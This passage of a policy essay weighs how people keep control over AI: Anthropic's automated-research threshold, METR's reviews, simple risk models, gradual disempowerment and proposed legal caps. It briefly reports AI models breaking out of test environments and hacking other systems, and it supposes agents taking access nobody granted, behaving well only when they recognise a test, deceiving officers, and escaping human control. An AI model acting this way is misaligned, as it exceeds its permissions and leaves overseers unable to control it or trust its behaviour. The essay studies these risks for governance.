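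Better methods depend in turn on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, and computing power does not grow faster, the speed at which methods improve rises with the square root of the work. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raised the figure to about ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

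Cotra acknowledges that the estimate is very uncertain. It roughly agrees with informal reports by Anthropic's staff, who put the gain from internal models at about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their own work. Still, the calculation shows why human review is under special pressure here. If AI lets a team do ten days' work in one, a manager who takes a day to approve an experiment holds up as much work as the team used to do in two weeks.

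METR measured how fast the models improve, not how much they decide. People could in principle direct all of this research while AI carried it out. Anthropic wrote in November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. But *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company also warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes on more of its work. People who cannot follow a process have little control over it, even if they still approve the results.

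### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy places something like a burden of proof on the company itself. The policy sets a threshold for automated research, which Anthropic meets if it has a model that could replace all of its researchers and engineers. Anthropic also meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as two years would have brought without much help from AI, and AI is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the speed-up.

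In August 2026, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures behind Anthropic's report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

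On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models. Counting expectations is prudent, because an acceleration appears in test scores only after the research that caused it. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had admitted that it noticed a past acceleration only after it had happened. But the company did not name the future models or give its forecasts, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

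Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop or slow down, or to put a human back in charge of each decision. As Zinner describes the policy, the company plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and public risk reports that outsiders review. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar auditing and monitoring, but they wanted it backed by regulation. The policy also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

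Competition explains much of this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. An airline that keeps two pilots knows its competitors must do the same, but Anthropic has no such assurance if it keeps humans in control.

### Who outside the company could refuse?

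METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot forbid it from doing anything. It worked at the company by invitation, and although it was unpaid, it could publish only what Anthropic allowed. In a May 2026 review, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR noted that the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests. By then, Claude Opus 4.6, the model in question, had been on sale for about three months. Aviation regulators would not have certified an aircraft whose safety case had such gaps.

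Anthropic's unusual structure gives some power to people without a financial stake. Independent trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In most other shareholder votes after the share sale, a company owned by the seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes, so ordinary investors could not outvote it. The trustees are the closest thing to an outside body that could refuse. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule them, and he thinks they look more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

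The government has more power but few routine ways to use it here. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, can punish a company for misleading investors, but it does not judge whether the company's research is safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the unredacted assessment, which would at least let legislators see the evidence. The president can put heavy pressure on a company, as the dispute over military uses of Claude showed, but in that case the government wanted fewer limits on AI.

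Public fear could still matter. AP (2026) reported METR's findings amid calls for a slowdown. But the public has no direct way to refuse an experiment inside an AI company, because the experiment doesn't need customers. By contrast, a passenger who distrusts pilotless aircraft can refuse to board one, and a patient can insist on seeing a doctor.

Missing evidence therefore has opposite effects in aviation and AI. In Europe, it helped keep the two-pilot rule in place. At Anthropic, METR saw much of the evidence but could not publish most of the important parts, and the research continued because it needed no one's approval.

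## Would caps in some fields be enough, and can new ones be built?

Human control looks likely to last longest in licensed work such as flying and medicine, and to weaken first inside the companies that build AI. A cap removes the risk in its own field only if a disaster has to begin in the field where it does its damage. Otherwise, a system could gain money or access in a field without a cap and then cause harm in a field that has one.

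### Two models of partial caps

Both models here are illustrations with made-up numbers, since nobody knows the real probabilities.

Suppose that ten fields use AI, and that each has a 1% chance of a disaster over some period, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

If people capped nine of the fields and the caps worked perfectly, the chance would fall to 1%. That would remove about nine tenths of the risk, even though one field had no limits.

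That result assumes that the caps work fully and that the fields are equally dangerous. If the nine caps removed only half of the risk in their fields, because many reviewers approved everything, the total risk would still be about 5.4%. If the uncapped field carried a 5% risk and the others 0.5% each, capping those nine would only lower the total from about 9.2% to 5%.

Now suppose that trouble can spread. Let *s* be the chance that a system in the one uncapped field gains enough money, computer access or influence to cause a disaster despite the caps elsewhere. With *m* fields uncapped, the total risk is

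1 − (1 − *s*) × 0.99^*m*.

Capping nine fields cuts the total from about 14% to about 6% if *s* is 5%, but only from about 28% to 21% if *s* is 20%. Capping other fields cannot bring the total below *s*, no matter how many are capped.

If people instead capped only the field from which trouble could spread, the total would be about 8.6%, whatever *s* was before the cap. When *s* is above about 8%, capping that one field does more good than capping the other nine.

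AI research is the most obvious candidate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which can already pass hours of work to other agents. These systems use a great deal of computing power and help shape the models that hospitals, banks and armies will use later.

Caps elsewhere might still stop some of the spread. A system with plenty of money could not itself turn the keys in a missile launch centre. It would have to deceive or persuade the officers, who can check an order against codes it may not have. So *s* should be lowest where a disaster requires a physical act by people with their own sources of information.

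### Evidence that would separate the models

Incident records could help show which model is closer to the truth if they listed where each failure began and where it did harm. Under the first model, nearly all failures would stay in one field.

Some AI systems have already escaped the settings they were confined to. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Even a few such cases count against fields being completely independent of one another, although an intrusion that engineers find and stop is far from a disaster. In November, attackers hit Britain's work and pensions department, and the government suspects that AI tools helped them, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need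 to draw a line in the sand* (2026). If so, no rule about how officials decide on pensions would have prevented the attack. But people presumably chose the target, so the attack is better evidence that harm crosses between fields than that AI systems gain power for themselves.

The number of fields that rely on the same model also matters. If all ten relied on one model with a 1% chance of a catastrophic fault, the chance of a disaster would be 1% instead of 9.6%, but all ten fields would fail together. Capping nine of the fields would leave the chance at 1% and limit the damage to one field.

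Developers could estimate part of *s* by giving an agent ordinary permissions in a simulated company and counting how often it obtained access that nobody had granted. If it never did so in 300 trials, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1% in that setting. The result would be weaker evidence about a more capable agent, or about one that behaved well because it recognised the test.

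### Losing influence without a disaster

Both models count disasters, but some of the risk may not take that form. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through incremental changes, even without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or openly hostile systems.

Their argument starts from institutions having needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These people can quit, vote or refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of the work, institutions have less reason to care what people want. Losing influence in one area can then cause people to lose it in another. For example, a company with hardly any employees can spend some of its earnings lobbying for laws that let it delegate even more to AI.

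The delegations would look ordinary, such as a bank letting an AI system assess loans, a newspaper letting one choose its stories, or a ministry letting one draft regulations. A single mistake in any of these does little harm, so few organisations would pay for a careful reviewer. Caps arose in cockpits and nuclear command, where one error could kill many people. Similar caps would mostly miss a loss of human influence that happens through thousands of small decisions.

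*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related path, in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. In its example, AI takes over so many jobs that people can no longer afford basic needs. The paper concludes that much of the prevention would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A rule about who approves a decision doesn't manage adoption or meet those needs.

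The usual reply, which Narayanan and Kapoor's work supports, is that limited permissions and resilient institutions keep local failures from spreading. A program that can only score loan applications may lead the bank to make bad loans, but it cannot use the bank's money for other purposes. If it performs badly, the bank can replace it, and courts and regulators can step in if the bank does not.

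Limited permissions are a good defense against a system that takes authority nobody gave it. They help less in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people grant the permissions one at a time, usually for sensible reasons. Resilient institutions matter more there because they can take authority back, as Washington's metro did when it returned to manual driving after a fatal crash, and as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits. Both still had people who could drive without the machine, and neither depended on the machine's owner for money.

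*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the loss of human influence. Researchers should be able to measure some of that loss by tracking how often officials reject AI drafts, whether an agency can work for a week without the AI system, and how much of a government's revenue still comes from people's wages. If these measures stay steady while delegation grows, the reply looks right.

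### Have people held back technology on purpose?

Many of the older caps were partly accidental, but a cap on AI research would have to be deliberate. Officials wrote the rules on launching missiles mainly to restrain people, and legislators reserved prescribing for licensed practitioners with little thought of computers.

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has surveyed about 160 candidate cases of technological delay or restraint. If even one in ten is genuine, those 16 cases are enough to refute the claim that people always build what they can. But we can't tell from the list how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the technologies that people went ahead and built.

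The main objection is that people gave up some of these technologies for technical or economic reasons. For example, President Kennedy cancelled the American nuclear-powered bomber in 1961. It needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and long-range missiles could do its job. Fear of a reactor falling out of the sky may have contributed, but the project would probably have ended anyway. A similar objection is that airliners keep two pilots because no machine can yet replace one.

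Other cases look more like choices. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop certain experiments they already knew how to do, which combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed the experiments under safety rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, and regulators relaxed the rules as the work proved safer than feared. The restrictions served as a successful trial period rather than a lasting cap. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them widely, but armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy.

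The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. An agreement to limit AI research would also be hard to verify, since a government cannot easily see how another country uses its data centres.

A cap on autonomy is a smaller sacrifice than giving up a technology, because people can still use the machine under supervision. But a cap is harder to maintain. If a government cancels a bomber, it has no bomber to misuse, but a company with a capable AI system could stop supervising it any time its staff were busy.

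### What the current attempts would change

The table scores current attempts to build new caps on some of the conditions that kept humans in charge in other fields, and on whether the caps cover research inside AI companies.

| Attempt | Can an outside authority refuse? | Must the developer show safety first? | Are rivals bound? | Does it reach AI research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Partly | Partly, often by checking itself | In the EU | No |
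| SAFE AI Act (US draft) | Yes | Yes | In the US | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (US bill) | Yes | Yes | In the US | Not clearly |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Yes | Partly | In the US | Not clearly |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days (proposal) | An agency could lengthen the wait | No | In the US | Yes |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | No | No | Yes |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | Not so far | Not so far | Perhaps, among G20 members | Perhaps |
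| Microsoft's draft code | No | No | No | Only for Microsoft's own models |

### Europe's oversight rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to pick overseers with the necessary training and authority. Breaking the high-risk rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

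For most uses, this means a human supervises the system and can intervene, but doesn't have to approve each decision. The law is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although governments can exempt the police and border authorities.

The rule could still produce caps in name only. Cigna's doctors had the training and authority to reject a denial but did not open the patients' files. Article 14 requires developers to help overseers stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much, but overseers who know this still need time and information. The rule's effect will depend heavily on whether inspectors check what overseers actually do.

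The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but companies will not have to comply for some time. In April, The Framework Newsletter (2026) described negotiations over moving the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported that the amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline. By the time the rules apply, many employers will have had years to get used to working without them.

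The Act also leaves out military systems, and research and testing before a product goes on the market. In the second model, capping the nine fields and leaving *s* alone would help.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American bills on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place, but none has passed.

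Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to aviation regulation, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. But a company can use a new model for its own research before releasing it, so the approval would come too late to control that use. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

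The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The bill does not require such a ban, so the cap would depend on who ran the agency.

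Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use. That would put the burden of proof on companies, as in aviation. But under the bill's emergency power, officials would presumably have to show the danger first, because the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the government could use it to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

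The emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If models kept improving at twice their earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic's, they would make as much progress in that time as they previously made in three years.

The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Liability gives developers a reason to keep human reviewers only while those reviewers prevent errors, but the oversight requirement could last longer.

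### A wait before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a limit aimed directly at AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists a "speed limit" as one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a slower pace overall. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

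With a wait of *w* days, a new model can help build a better one at most 365/*w* times a year, or four to six times for the proposed wait. This limit matters more as research speeds up. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by half for a company that needs 180 days to produce each new model, but makes it four times as long for a company that needs only 30.

But the wait would not guarantee that people stay in charge. On day 91 the new model could run the research alone, with nobody approving its experiments, unless the agency had extended the wait or another rule forbade it. Officials would also have to define what counts as improving a future model. Amodei himself describes a broad spectrum, from routine uses, such as writing code to filter data, to models that build their successors alone.

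Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, shorter than the one proposed, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calculated how long such waits might delay AI's escape from human control. If the escape came after six more generations of models, and nothing useful to the next model happened during each wait, 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days and the proposed waits by 360 to 540 days. Both figures are probably too high, because older models would continue the research during the waits.

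Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not others do. The company did delay the start of its next model's main training from November to January. Amodei said this let it put more staff on security and fix over 18,000 problems in its internal systems, so even a short delay can be useful. But Anthropic chose the delay and can end it, which makes it weaker than a rule that somebody else enforces.

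### A compact and a code

Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve the public good.

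An agreement that included both the United States and China would address the problem of rivals better than any national law. So far the plan gives nobody the power to refuse a dangerous project, and it promises to keep humans on the loop, able to step in. Like the nuclear pledges, it could also be hard to verify. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards, which may turn the plan's aims into something inspectors can test.

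The institute has also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Microsoft is trying to build the limit into its own models. Its draft code of conduct for them ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model would have to accept being shut down, and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. If models reliably followed the code, this would lower *s*, since a system that stays within its permissions does not try to gain more.

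Microsoft published the draft in September without having used it in training, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. No outside body would enforce the code, and customers might prefer a rival's model that finishes the job. Amodei is more hopeful about competition, writing that when recruits say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, other companies become much more interested in it. Competition may well spread practices that attract staff or customers, but it is less likely to spread one that makes a company lose its lead.

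### The case against new caps

Caps can delay benefits as well as harm. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a rule that delayed it by 90 days would lead to about 25,000 deaths. If advanced AI could kill all eight billion people, the rule would need to lower the chance of that by three in a million to save as many lives on average. People who believe the danger is real will think that is easy to achieve, but the rule might not lower the danger at all, and nobody can measure a change that small.

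How much a cap delays also depends on what it covers. Requiring a doctor to approve prescriptions slows one use of AI, while making AI research wait delays every use of the next model.

Caps can also protect the companies that are already ahead. A $20 million audit is a small expense for a company worth hundreds of billions but could put a start-up out of business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) supports regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) says a leaked bill that Anthropic was circulating in October is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thinks the bill would serve the company's business interests.

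Amodei's November essay is tougher than that reputation suggests. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei opposes weakening companies' liability and says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. The waiting period also helps leading companies less than a licence would, because a rule that applied only to models that advance the frontier would delay the leader and let the companies behind it catch up.

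The most difficult objection is that rivals may not comply. Suppose the leading company is 180 days ahead of a competitor that ignores the rule, and its lead shrinks by the full waiting period with each new model. A 90-day wait would use up the lead in two generations, while a 14-day wait would take nearly 13. A company that cares about its lead therefore has good reason to choose 14 days for itself and ask for 90 days for everyone.

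A national law could solve this problem among American companies but not between countries. Amodei considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would rather slow China down by restricting its access to advanced chips, while seeking an agreement with it on safety. These aims may conflict, since China has less reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to hold it back. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither country could use it to check whether the other is keeping to a waiting period.
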